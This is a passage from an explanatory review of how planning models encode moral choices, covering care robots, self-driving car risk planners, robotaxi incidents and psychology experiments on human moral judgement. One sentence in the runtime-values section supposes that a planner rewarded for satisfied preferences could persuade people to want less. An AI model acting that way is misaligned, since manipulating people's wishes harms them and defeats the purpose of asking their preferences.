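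Kanwal and colleagues also interpret moral theories as different ways to use limited resources. In their descriptions, which they call caricatures, utilitarians consider many people and look moderately far ahead, while contractualists consider few people but look further. Virtue ethicists rely on habits they have already learned and don't look ahead at all. People with the same values could therefore disagree because they simplify the situation differently.

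The formalism assumes that the true welfare function and the effects of actions are known, and that the planner finds the best plan its simplified model allows. Nobody knows the true welfare function for a real household, so nobody can calculate the regret of a real care robot.

The form of the welfare function also favours some moral views. Kanwal and colleagues say they don't argue for any ethical theory, but a sum of terms for individuals and pairs can't generally express the welfare of the worst-off person among three or more people. A contractualist could reasonably refuse to be judged by how closely they approximate such a sum.

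The formalism also covers merging people into units, but not omitting them. Everyone in the full graph must belong to some unit, and the planner still evaluates its plans by their true effects on everyone. A robot whose designer forgot to include the cleaner is therefore in a worse position than any planner in this theory.

### Values that change during operation

All the models so far keep the same values throughout. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) propose that machines update their values while they operate. They use the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, which covers law, regulation and safety, and soft ethics, which covers the choices these leave open. Hard ethics sets fixed limits, and the people affected can renegotiate everything within them.

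One example is a drone that monitors the environment. It must always obey aviation rules, but the balance between data quality, local residents' privacy and disturbance to wildlife can vary with the season and the place. At design time, developers would specify how the drone learns about preferences, updates them and detects conflicts, but would leave "empty slots" for the preferences themselves.

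The same could apply to the care robot. Suppose the person in its care agrees in spring that the robot may tell their daughter about missed doses, then withdraws that permission in autumn. A robot with a fixed reward function would keep telling her until a developer changed the reward values. Under the proposal, the robot would record the new preference, check it against the fixed limits, make a new plan and keep a record for auditors.

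The daughter may object, and then someone has to decide whether she has a say. Autili and colleagues stress that the negotiation process itself raises ethical questions, including who takes part, who represents them and what they are told. They leave open how to include affected people who can't take part, and how to update preferences without enabling manipulation. These questions are urgent for a care robot because some of the people it looks after may have dementia.

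Manipulation could also come from the planner. If its model includes how conversation changes what people want, and its reward is the number of preferences it satisfies, the best policy may be to persuade people to want less.

The paper sets out a research agenda and says that it offers no concrete solution. Under its proposal, designers would make fewer decisions in advance, but they would still choose the fixed limits and the slots. If no slot covers what the robot tells relatives, the person can't negotiate it. Designers who use ethical embedding would also have to recalculate the weight of the moral rewards after each change.

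### Would a richer model solve the problem?

Developers could fix many of these examples by adding what is missing. The care robot's model could record visitors and naps, and its actions could include asking why someone refuses. In a similar example from Nashed and colleagues' 2023 paper, if the power company's model recorded which neighbourhoods have backup generators, the designer could reduce the penalty for outages there because those outages do less harm.

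A planning model includes a moral consideration only if someone thinks to add it. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein describe a meal planner that accounts only for nutrition and leaves out allergies, religious rules, taste, cost, whether the user cooks for dependents and how suppliers treat their workers. Most people would think to add allergies, but fewer would think of the suppliers. Simulations may not reveal such gaps, because designers also build the simulators and may leave out the same things.

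The 2023 paper concludes that the flaws of a planning model are nearly impossible to find without using the system in the real world, which is expensive and often unsafe. Developers can test a policy under many transition probabilities, but this only helps with outcomes already in the model. The researchers knew of no rigorous empirical studies of the harm that planning systems cause in use, including who is harmed, and no general method for predicting how a change to a model will affect people.

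Even when developers know what a model leaves out, adding it makes planning slower. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) studies planners that may have to stop and replan in unsafe states because their models are simplified. Using a full model can always reduce this risk, but it would give up the speed that simplifying is meant to provide.

Gathering more detail can also intrude on people's privacy, for example if the robot searches the bin for a pill. The person in the robot's care may accept being watched in return for better treatment, but a visiting friend may never have been asked to agree to it.

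Some of the judgements would still be needed even if the model were complete and accurate. The shortages were already predicted correctly, so better probabilities would not help the neighbourhood whose power supply had been neglected. Adding the cleaner to the care robot's model would not determine how much the cleaner's convenience should count against the health of the person being cared for.

Since developers can't avoid simplifying, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein want them to say openly what they have left out. For small problems, they suggest starting with as full a model as possible and then solving parts of it, so that others can see and criticise each simplification. For larger ones, they recommend written statements and standards like those for consumer products. The care robot's developers could state in writing that it doesn't recognise visitors, can't ask why someone refuses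 medicine and plans only a month ahead. A family could then decide whether to leave the robot alone with somebody who often refuses medicine.

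## How do planning models compare with the decisions self-driving cars face?

Developers of self-driving cars also have to decide what their planning models leave out. But much of the public debate about these cars concerns a dilemma simpler than any model the developers use. A car is about to crash and can only stay on course or swerve, and either choice will kill somebody. As a planning problem, this has one step and two actions whose outcomes are certain, so the only thing left to decide is which outcome is better.

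### The Moral Machine

In 2016, researchers put versions of this dilemma on a website and asked visitors what the car should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. Each version showed two groups of one to five characters, and the visitor chose which group would die. The versions varied in nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The website collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people took part, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*.

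Because each dilemma varied several factors at once, the researchers estimated the effect of each factor averaged over the others. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for elderly ones.

Awad and colleagues also grouped 130 countries by their participants' answers and found three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in a "Southern" cluster of mostly Latin American countries. Participants from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

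A manufacturer could not simply program these answers into a car. In 2017, a German government commission proposed rules for automated driving that prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age. The participants also chose to take part, so they may not represent the populations of their countries.

*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) argues that the dilemma's format produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment. Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose who died, so they could not answer that the car should ignore age or sex. When Bigman and Gray offered people the option of treating everyone equally, most took it. The Moral Machine therefore has the same weakness as a planning model that omits an available action.

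### What the dilemma fixes in advance

Awad and colleagues' scenarios treat the outcomes and the characters' identities as 100% certain, which they call technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. The dilemma also fixes several other things that vary in traffic.

| | In the dilemma | In traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Each choice kills a known group | Each path changes the chance and severity of several possible crashes |
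| Options | Stay on course or swerve | Many combinations of steering and braking, which the car can revise as it moves |
| Earlier choices | None, because the brakes have already failed | Earlier choices of speed and distance affect which crashes the car can still avoid |
| Law | Pedestrians may be crossing illegally, but the car has no legal duties | The law tells the car when to stop, give way or slow down |

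Philosophers have criticised the comparison with trolley cases on similar grounds. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) identify three differences. Many people decide in advance how a car should behave, whereas in a trolley case one bystander decides on the spot. Trolley cases also set aside moral and legal responsibility, and they treat outcomes as certain rather than risky.

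In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) adds that the assumptions behind the dilemma are in tension, because the car must have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to choose its victim. He recommends studying ordinary situations instead, such as a crosswalk with a limited view. Each involves only a small risk, but cars face these situations so often that how they handle them matters a great deal.

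In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2020) rejects four arguments for ignoring trolley problems, including the claims that such cases will never happen and that they differ morally from real driving. He thinks they can help us work out which moral principles should apply to self-driving cars.

This defence works best for the question of which facts a planner may use. If a pedestrian's age should not matter when death is certain, it is hard to see why it should matter when death is only possible. But an engineer can't use the dilemma to decide how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to reduce a small risk to a cyclist, because the dilemma includes neither delays nor small risks.

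### How a car chooses its path

In the usual method, as Wang describes it, the planning software compares a set of trajectories at every time step. A trajectory is a possible path with a position and speed for each moment of the next few seconds. The software calculates a cost for each trajectory by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, and the car follows the one with the lowest cost. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. According to Wang, nobody claims that these weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

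The weights still distribute risk. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving towards the truck increases the risk to the car, while moving towards the cyclist increases the risk to the cyclist. The table gives invented figures for serious injuries per 10 million such passes.

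| Position of the car | Cyclists injured | Passengers injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer the cyclist | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| In the middle | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Nearer the truck | 1 | 5 | 6 |

If every injury has the same weight, the car stays in the middle. If an engineer gives injuries to passengers 2.5 times the weight, the costs become 7.5, 8 and 13.5, and the car moves towards the cyclist. Over 100 million passes, that change spares 10 passengers and injures 20 more cyclists, but someone watching a single pass would not notice anything wrong.

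Azim Shariff, a Moral Machine researcher, called this the "statistical trolley problem" in an interview with Inside Science. The choice between victims appears only in the casualty totals. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to favour passengers. Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that cars should minimise overall risk but preferred cars that would protect them first.

### A planner designed to share risk

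In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) tried to set these weights ethically. A 2021 framework by Geisslinger and others already included minimising overall risk, giving priority to the worst-off and treating people equally. The 2022 planner adds responsibility and a maximum acceptable risk.

The planner first calculates the risk to each road user on each trajectory. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends largely on how abruptly the collision changes a road user's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, this change is

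Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car moving at 15 m/s hits a cyclist from behind, and the cyclist and bicycle weigh 90 kg and are moving at 5 m/s. The cyclist's velocity changes by about 9.4 m/s and the car's by only 0.6 m/s.

A formula fitted to US crash data then converts this change into the probability of a serious injury, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers deliberately leave out age, gender and quality of life, so the planner cannot act on the strong preference for sparing the young found in the Moral Machine experiment.

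The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels:

1. valid
2. over the maximum acceptable risk
3. leading to a collision
4. physically impossible

The planner chooses only from trajectories in the best level available. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum risk and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time it loses. Among valid trajectories, the planner weighs risk against comfort and progress. If no trajectory is valid, it considers only risk.

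The risk part of the cost combines four principles, as Geisslinger and colleagues write in the first preprint:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B, the Bayes term, is the average risk to all road users.
- J_E, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M, the maximin term, is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability, raised to a power γ of at least 1. Since harm is at most 1, a larger γ makes this term smaller.
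- J_R, the responsibility term, is the sum of each person's risk multiplied by r, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that measures their responsibility for the danger. Subtracting it makes the planner give less weight to people who caused the danger.

The equality term can make everyone less safe. Suppose one trajectory gives two road users risks of 1 and 4, and another gives both a risk of 5. If average risk and equality have equal weights and nothing else differs, the first trajectory scores 5.5 (an average of 2.5 plus a difference of 3) and the second scores 5 (an average of 5 plus a difference of 0). The planner picks the lower score, so it chooses the second trajectory, although it is worse for both people. This can happen whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk.

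The responsibility term has a similar problem. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without benefit. But in the preprint's formulas, the Bayes term is an average and the responsibility term is a sum. With four road users, each person's risk counts for a quarter in the average, so the risk of anyone with an r above 0.25 has a negative weight when the two terms are combined. The risk cost then falls as that person's risk rises, unless the other terms offset this. Dividing the responsibility term by the number of road users would fix the problem.

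The planner also assigns responsibility, based on traffic rules, the danger that a type of vehicle brings to the road, and the options each road user has. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

### From simulation to the road

The researchers compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users do not react to the car, and gave the other ethical principles equal weights.

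The comparison focused on the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, since most risks were close to zero. The ethical planner exposed the car to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed others to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

In the simulated crashes, total harm to road users outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the difference from the risk results to inaccuracies in their risk model and the small number of accidents. The results therefore show that the ethical planner reduces the risk it estimates for others, but not that it injures fewer of them.

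The Technical University of Munich announced that its researchers would test the software on the road with a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023). The 2022 paper had set neither final weights nor a maximum acceptable risk, and called for society to agree on these. Geisslinger's 2024 dissertation took a step toward this by using answers from a survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, to set the weights. A survey can show what people prefer on average, but a cyclist could still object to a weight chosen mostly by drivers.

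### Risk from other people's point of view

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) criticises the planner for estimating risk only from the car's perspective. A collision may harm one party more than the other, and the parties may differ in how much they know about what the other will do. For example, a self-driving car may be sure that it can safely cut in front of a slower vehicle whose driver has not yet seen it approaching in the blind spot.

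They say the earlier planner accounts for neither difference. This seems too strong about harm, because the planner's formula gives a cyclist and a car very different values. The criticism is fairer about knowledge, since the planner does not model what the other driver expects.

Their own planner can minimise one of three costs. The egoistic cost measures the risk to the car, estimated from the car's viewpoint. The altruistic cost measures the risk to others, estimated from their viewpoint, and the collective cost is the average of the two. The planner also tries to follow its route at a set speed.

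Tolksdorf and colleagues tested these costs in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 recorded highway scenes. They also varied how uncertain other road users were about the car's next move. Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic cost led to the highest overall risk because it put the car in so much danger.

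The car's behaviour changed in ways a considerate driver might recognise. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when others could predict its movements well, but slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back when they were less certain. At the T-junctions, the collective cost reduced the average distance travelled by at most about 1%.

The percentages are based on the same kind of risk estimate that the planner minimises, so they don't show how many crashes the planner would prevent. The researchers set the uncertainty about the other drivers by hand, because models that predict this uncertainty are still at an early stage. The simulated drivers didn't react to the car, although a real driver might brake when somebody merges in front of them.

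The collective cost counts each vehicle as one road user, so a bus with 40 passengers has the same weight as a car with one driver unless the estimate of harm includes the number of passengers.

### A crosswalk with a blocked view

*Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) models one of the ordinary situations that Himmelreich recommends, in which a car approaches a partly hidden crosswalk. The researchers translated values such as safety, legality and mobility into engineering requirements. Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), so the car controls its speed according to its belief about whether a pedestrian is crossing.

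An invented example shows how such a model works. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hidden pedestrian is about to step out. If the pedestrian steps out and the car has kept its speed, the car will hit them, for a penalty of 1,000 points. If the car slows down, it can stop in time but loses three seconds, with a penalty of one point per second. Keeping its speed has an expected penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points, compared with 3 points for slowing down, so the car slows down.

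As the car gets closer, it can see more of the crosswalk. If it has seen 80% of the hidden area and found it empty, the chance that someone is in the rest falls to 0.002 / 0.992, or about 0.2%. The expected penalty for keeping its speed is now about 2 points, less than the 3 points for slowing down, so the car can speed up again.

The moral judgement in this example is the ratio of the 1,000-point collision penalty to the penalty of one point per second. That ratio determines whether the car slows down, which is decided before the trolley dilemma starts. With a collision penalty of 200 points, the car would not have slowed down at all, and by the time the pedestrian appeared it would have been too late to choose well.

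Thornton and colleagues described their model as a first iteration. Tolksdorf and colleagues' work suggests that the model could also account for what pedestrians can see, since a pedestrian behind a parked van can't see the car either. A planner that considered this might slow down earlier, even if the car had a good chance of stopping in time.

### Robotaxis near school buses and pedestrians

Robotaxis now carry passengers without a driver, and some of their failures are on public record. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several American cities, after one of its cars in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo said that neither the lights nor the stop sign was visible from the car's position.

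The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year. At least five happened after Waymo updated its software to address the problem. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct the software.

If Waymo's account is right, the Atlanta case was at least partly a failure of perception. The Austin cases look like failures to follow a rule. The law already requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its signals on, so the cars did not have to weigh the children's safety against the passengers' time. A planning model could easily represent this rule as a forbidden state, as in Svegliato and colleagues' driving simulations, but the rule would work only if the car recognised the bus and its signals.

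These categories are hard to tell apart from the car's behavior alone. A car whose planner lacks the rule and a car whose planner treats it as a finite penalty may both drive past the bus. Investigators would need to know what the car detected and how its software evaluated the options.

An older crash shows how a perception failure can turn a sensible action into a dangerous one. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. A technical review commissioned by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, and no amount of weight on the pedestrian's safety would have helped when the software hadn't detected that she was under the car.

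A crash in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 is closer to the crosswalk problem. Waymo reported that a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. Its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

Waymo's comparison covers the reaction to the child, but not the decision to approach at 17 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. Perception and traffic rules only partly answer that question, because a car can obey the speed limit, detect a child as early as possible, and still be going too fast. How much it should slow down for children it cannot yet see depends on how its designers weigh a few seconds of delay against a small chance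 of injuring a child.

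## How do people make moral decisions?

People also have to decide how fast to drive past a school, but they aren't given a reward function to maximise. Psychologists have found that people avoid acts they have learned to associate with harm, make exceptions to rules, imagine what others would agree to, refuse some trades whatever they are offered, and fail to think of some options. People are also often inconsistent, so the evidence on how they decide doesn't show that they decide well.

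### Learned aversion and forecasts

Many people find it distressing to fire a fake gun at somebody, even though they know that nothing bad will happen. In 2013, the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed an explanation using two terms from reinforcement learning. In model-based learning, a person uses a mental model of the world to predict what each act will lead to and picks the best one, much as an MDP planner does. In model-free learning, a person stores a value for the act itself, based on how it turned out before, and doesn't predict what it will lead to this time. In his account, firing a gun at someone has a very low stored value, so it feels wrong even when the gun is fake.

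In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) tested which kind of learning people use when their choices can hurt someone else. They analysed 9,792 choices by 36 people. In some blocks, a bad choice meant a painful electric shock for the participant, and in others for a stranger. The researchers delivered a tenth of the shocks at the end of the experiment.

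Each trial had two steps. The participant chose one of two pictures, which led to one of two coloured zones. They then chose again within that zone and got either a shock or nothing. Each picture led to its usual zone about 70% of the time and to the other zone the rest of the time. The chance of a shock within each zone kept changing, so participants had to keep learning.

The unusual trips show which kind of learning a person is using. Suppose picture A usually leads to the blue zone, but this time it leads to the yellow zone and a shock follows. A model-free learner avoids A next time because of the shock, while a model-based learner chooses A again because it is still the best way to stay out of the yellow zone.

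| What happened last time | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual zone, shock | switches picture | switches picture |
| Usual zone, no shock | repeats the choice | repeats the choice |
| Unusual zone, shock | switches picture | repeats the choice |
| Unusual zone, no shock | repeats the choice | switches picture |

Participants mixed model-free and model-based decision-making. On a scale from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based), they averaged 0.55 when protecting themselves and 0.45 when protecting the stranger. The difference came from trials that followed a shock. Participants more readily abandoned a picture that had led to pain for the stranger than one that had led to pain for themselves, whichever zone it had led to. Their reactions to trials without a shock and their decision times did not differ between the two conditions, which makes it unlikely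 that they were just paying less attention to the stranger.

After an unusual trip, this reaction is a mistake, because the participant gives up the picture that would usually have kept the stranger out of the dangerous zone. It did the stranger little harm here, because model-based choices did not lead to better outcomes in this version of the task, but it could do more harm elsewhere. For example, a carer who once hurt a patient with a certain kind of lift may avoid it for years, even when it is the safest one for another patient.

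The difference between 0.55 and 0.45 is modest, and 36 people is a small sample. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, a study from January 2026, supports a similar conclusion. It reports less model-based choice on behalf of others, whereas Lockwood and colleagues' regression showed more model-free behaviour and no reduction in model-based behaviour.

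The popular "dual-process" account is more doubtful. In this account, quick, automatic reactions produce deontological judgements and slow deliberation produces utilitarian ones. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique from December 2025, argues that the account is too broad to give firm predictions and that the evidence for it is contradictory. The evidence from the shock experiment is stronger because the two kinds of learning predict different choices. But the experiment only covers learning to avoid pain and doesn't involve conflicting duties.

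Model-free learners don't require the effects of actions to be specified in advance, as a planning model does, but they still choose like a planner, by assigning a value to each action and comparing the values. Q-learning, the model-free algorithm that trained the agent in the garbage game, works this way.

### Rules with exceptions

Almost everyone knows the rule against jumping a queue and can think of exceptions. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied which exceptions people accept. They recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about one queue, either at a deli (12 scenarios), for a bathroom (7) or at airport security (6).

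In one scenario, a customer eating soup at the deli has dropped his spoon and wants to ask for another without waiting. In others, a diabetic urgently needs sugar, or someone's flight leaves in three hours. Participants answered yes or no to whether skipping the line was acceptable. They rated how it would affect the people at the front, middle and back of the line, the line as a whole, and the person skipping it. They also rated how things would go if everyone in that situation did the same.

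Approval of jumping the queue varied gradually from one scenario to the next. If people had followed the rule "never jump the queue", hardly anyone would have approved in any scenario. If they had followed the rule "you may jump the queue unless you want the main service", such as buying a sandwich, approval would have been near 100% in some scenarios and near zero in the rest.

Awad and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people weren't applying a simple rule. But each participant could only answer yes or no, so the gradual pattern appears only when their answers are combined. If 70% of people have a rule that allows exceptions for medical needs and 40% have one that allows them for dropped spoons, the group will look flexible even though each member follows a fixed rule.

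The ratings are better evidence that people think about consequences. Approval was most closely related to what would happen if everyone did the same. It was also related to the effects on the people waiting, but not to the benefit for the person who jumped the queue. A planner that added up everyone's welfare would count that benefit too.

Asking for the ratings before or after the verdict made no difference in any of the 25 scenarios. The researchers suspect that people had weighed the effects before giving a verdict. People may instead have decided first and then chosen ratings to match, and the results fit both explanations. Judgements about the airport differed from those about the deli and the bathroom, and the ratings did not fully account for the difference.

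Someone who judges queues this way doesn't need a complete list of exceptions, whereas a designer has to write one before a constrained planner starts. Like the planner, they still rely on predicted effects, at least for the people in line.

### Imagined agreement

Asking "what if everyone did that?" is called universalisation. It is a contractualist moral idea because it tests whether someone is claiming a privilege they couldn't grant to everyone else. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), by Sydney Levine and others, reports five studies of how adults and children use it.

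The studies used threshold problems, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but disastrous if many do. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a 2025 review, describes the main example, in which someone fishing in a lake can start using a new kind of hook that catches more fish. If enough people use it, the fish population will collapse.

Suppose the lake can support seven people using the new hook and only one person is using it so far. One more hook would do no harm, so someone who judged the act only by its own outcome would always allow it. Someone who universalises also considers how many people would like to use the hook. If only three would, they all can, but if twenty would, nobody should feel free to, because the fish would disappear if they all did.

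In the researchers' model, an act's acceptability is proportional to the change in expected utility if everyone interested felt free to do it. As the model predicts, participants' judgements depended on how many people were interested, on the threshold, and on how the two combined. The calculation resembles an MDP planner's, except that it evaluates a situation nobody expects to happen. The researchers claim only that people sometimes judge this way.

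Virtual bargaining is another form of imagined agreement, in which people ask what those affected would agree to if they could negotiate. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, tested it with a strange story so that participants couldn't rely on a familiar case. A wealthy stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as paint the mailbox blue. Hank has to accept or refuse immediately.

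The researchers recruited 360 people online and assigned each of them one of six offers made to Hank. Five were sums of money from $100 to $1 million, and the sixth was a threat to kill Hank's son if he refused. Each participant judged ten kinds of damage, from the blue mailbox to the demolition of the house. Another 100 people said how much money someone would want before letting the stranger do these things to their own property. The table shows what different accounts of moral judgement predict.

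| Account | Does a larger offer make the act more acceptable? | Does more damage make it less acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule against touching other people's property | no | no |
| Rule that treats more damage as a worse violation | no | yes |
| Greatest total benefit | yes | yes |
| Imagined agreement | yes | yes |

In a regression on logarithmic scales, acceptability rose with the offer (coefficient 0.136) and fell with the compensation people would demand (−0.212). The rules in the first two rows therefore can't explain the overall pattern, but the last two accounts fit these results equally well.

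To distinguish reasoning about outcomes from virtual bargaining, the researchers asked how much of the money Hank should give his neighbour. If only the total matters, it makes no difference who keeps the money. But two people bargaining might agree on the cost of repairs or an even split, because the neighbour could block the deal. After this and several more studies, Levine and colleagues concluded that people sometimes use virtual bargaining and that neither rules nor outcomes alone explain the results.

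Some psychologists go further and treat rules and outcome calculations as shortcuts to the agreement that people would reach in an ideal negotiation. On this view, people use a rule when working out the agreement would take too much effort, much as Kanwal and colleagues interpret moral theories as ways to use limited resources. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, are working towards a probabilistic model of the process. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a commentary, objects that computing capacity alone doesn't determine which process people use. It points out that model-free reactions persist, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people choose a process according to the effort it takes.

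People who make moral decisions by imagining an agreement don't need a reward function fixed in advance, because the answer depends on what the others want. But they need a model of those others, which can be wrong. Most people would accept a modest sum to have their mailbox painted blue, but a neighbour whose grandfather carved theirs might not.

### Refusing to trade

Imagined agreement fits the overall trend in responses to the story about Hank, but not the responses of most participants. Levine and colleagues report that 59.7% of participants judged every case they saw to be unacceptable. Approval rarely rose above half, whatever the sum of money, even for minor damage.

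Such refusals resemble what psychologists call taboo trade-offs, exchanges that people think are wrong even to consider, usually because they trade a moral value for money. Levine and colleagues cite work on these trade-offs by Philip Tetlock and others from 2000 for the strict view that no material benefit can justify breaking a basic moral rule.

The people who refused Hank's offers may not have thought of the neighbour's property as beyond price. The 100 people in the other group put prices on the same damage when the owner was the one selling. Those who refused may have objected to Hank selling something that wasn't his, or distrusted a story in which a stranger pays a million dollars for a blue mailbox.

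Approval was higher when the stranger threatened the life of Hank's son. Many people apparently accept sacrificing a neighbour's property to save a child's life, but not to gain a fortune. Because each participant saw only one offer, the study can't show whether any individual would make both judgements.

Refusing an offer at any price differs from the hard choices that Wang describes. Sartre's student can't say which option he prefers, whereas someone who rejects every offer has a firm preference that more money doesn't change. That person has no exchange rate of the kind a weighted sum requires, and ranks the options much as a planner with strict priorities does.

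### Options that do not come to mind

People can also avoid a trade-off by never considering it. Someone who has missed the last bus home might think of walking, phoning a friend or paying for a taxi. They could also steal a bicycle, but most people wouldn't think of it.

*Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) reports studies in which people recruited online read about events and said whether they were possible, either quickly or after some thought. When they had to answer quickly, they were more likely to call immoral events impossible and, to a lesser extent, irrational ones. The pattern also appeared with other wordings, such as asking what someone "could" or "might" do.

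These quick impressions seem to affect other judgements as well. When people judge whether someone was forced to do something, they have to consider what else the person could have done. Phillips and Cushman found that such judgements followed the quick list of possibilities more closely than the considered one.

Cushman told Harvard (2017) that ordinary people want to be practical about the world, and that it makes sense for them to focus on options worth their time. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *How we know what not to think*, a review of research from across the cognitive sciences. A person could do an unlimited number of things at any moment, but the ones people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable.

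Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the basic finding in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study plan before they collected the data. They also found that the effect depends on how immoral the act is, for example whether it is killing a person or torturing a child. They expected the effect to change in a war, where killing combatants is permitted, but it did not change as they had predicted. The quick filter may therefore be slow to adapt when a situation changes what is allowed.

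Children go further than adults in treating immoral acts as impossible. Phillips and other psychologists have found that children aged three to five say stealing is impossible and would take magic about as often as they say this of breaking a physical law.

The filter saves time, but it can also hide the right action. A passer-by who sees a small child locked in a hot car should probably break a window. But breaking a window damages someone's property, so the idea may occur to them later than looking for the driver or phoning for help.

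People make moral decisions without the complete list of actions that a planner requires. Like a planner, though, they can't choose an option that isn't under consideration. People filter out morally bad actions before weighing their options, much as Krarup and colleagues' planner removes such actions before its search begins, but people can reconsider an excluded action if they have time to think.

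### What people say and what they do

Apart from the shock experiment, these studies asked people about imaginary cases. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) compared such answers with a decision that appeared to have real victims. In a laboratory, students saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

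Of the 192 students who faced the real cages, 16% did not press the button. Another 83 students only read a description of the same situation, and 34% of them said they would not press it. Students were therefore about twice as likely to let the five mice suffer when the choice was hypothetical.

All the students had also rated ten standard trolley-type dilemmas. Among those asked only what they would do, students who approved more of sacrificing one to save several were more likely to say they would press the button (odds ratio 2.14). Among the students with the real cages, the relationship was weaker (1.35) and could easily have been due to chance. However, the students in this group who approved more of such sacrifices reported less doubt and discomfort.

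Hypothetical answers may still be related to behaviour. Finding one statistically significant result and one non-significant result doesn't prove that the two differ. The students who read the description did so straight after the ten dilemmas, which may have encouraged consistent answers, while the others faced the mice one to two weeks later. On average, the students in the laboratory were 55% sure that no shocks would come, though the results were similar when the researchers excluded those who were completely certain.

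The paper drew four published commentaries, to which Bostyn (2019) and a co-author replied. In one, *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford point out that their group had already compared hypothetical and real trolley problems. They also object that the mouse study never asked participants for a moral judgement. A student might press the button and still think it wrong, so acting differently from a hypothetical answer needn't mean that the student's morals had changed.

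Part of the gap between hypothetical and real moral decisions may come from how implausible imaginary cases can seem. According to *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, people are less willing to break a moral norm when a dilemma's options and consequences seem implausible. Readers may doubt that a large man's body would stop a trolley, for example, while people who face a dilemma in person have less reason to doubt the consequences.

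Bostyn et al. describe an earlier study, *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall et al., 2012), in which people were more willing to harm someone for money in a real situation than in a hypothetical version of it. This is a reason to be cautious about the participants who rejected every offer to Hank, since none of them was offered real money.

### Real shocks to people

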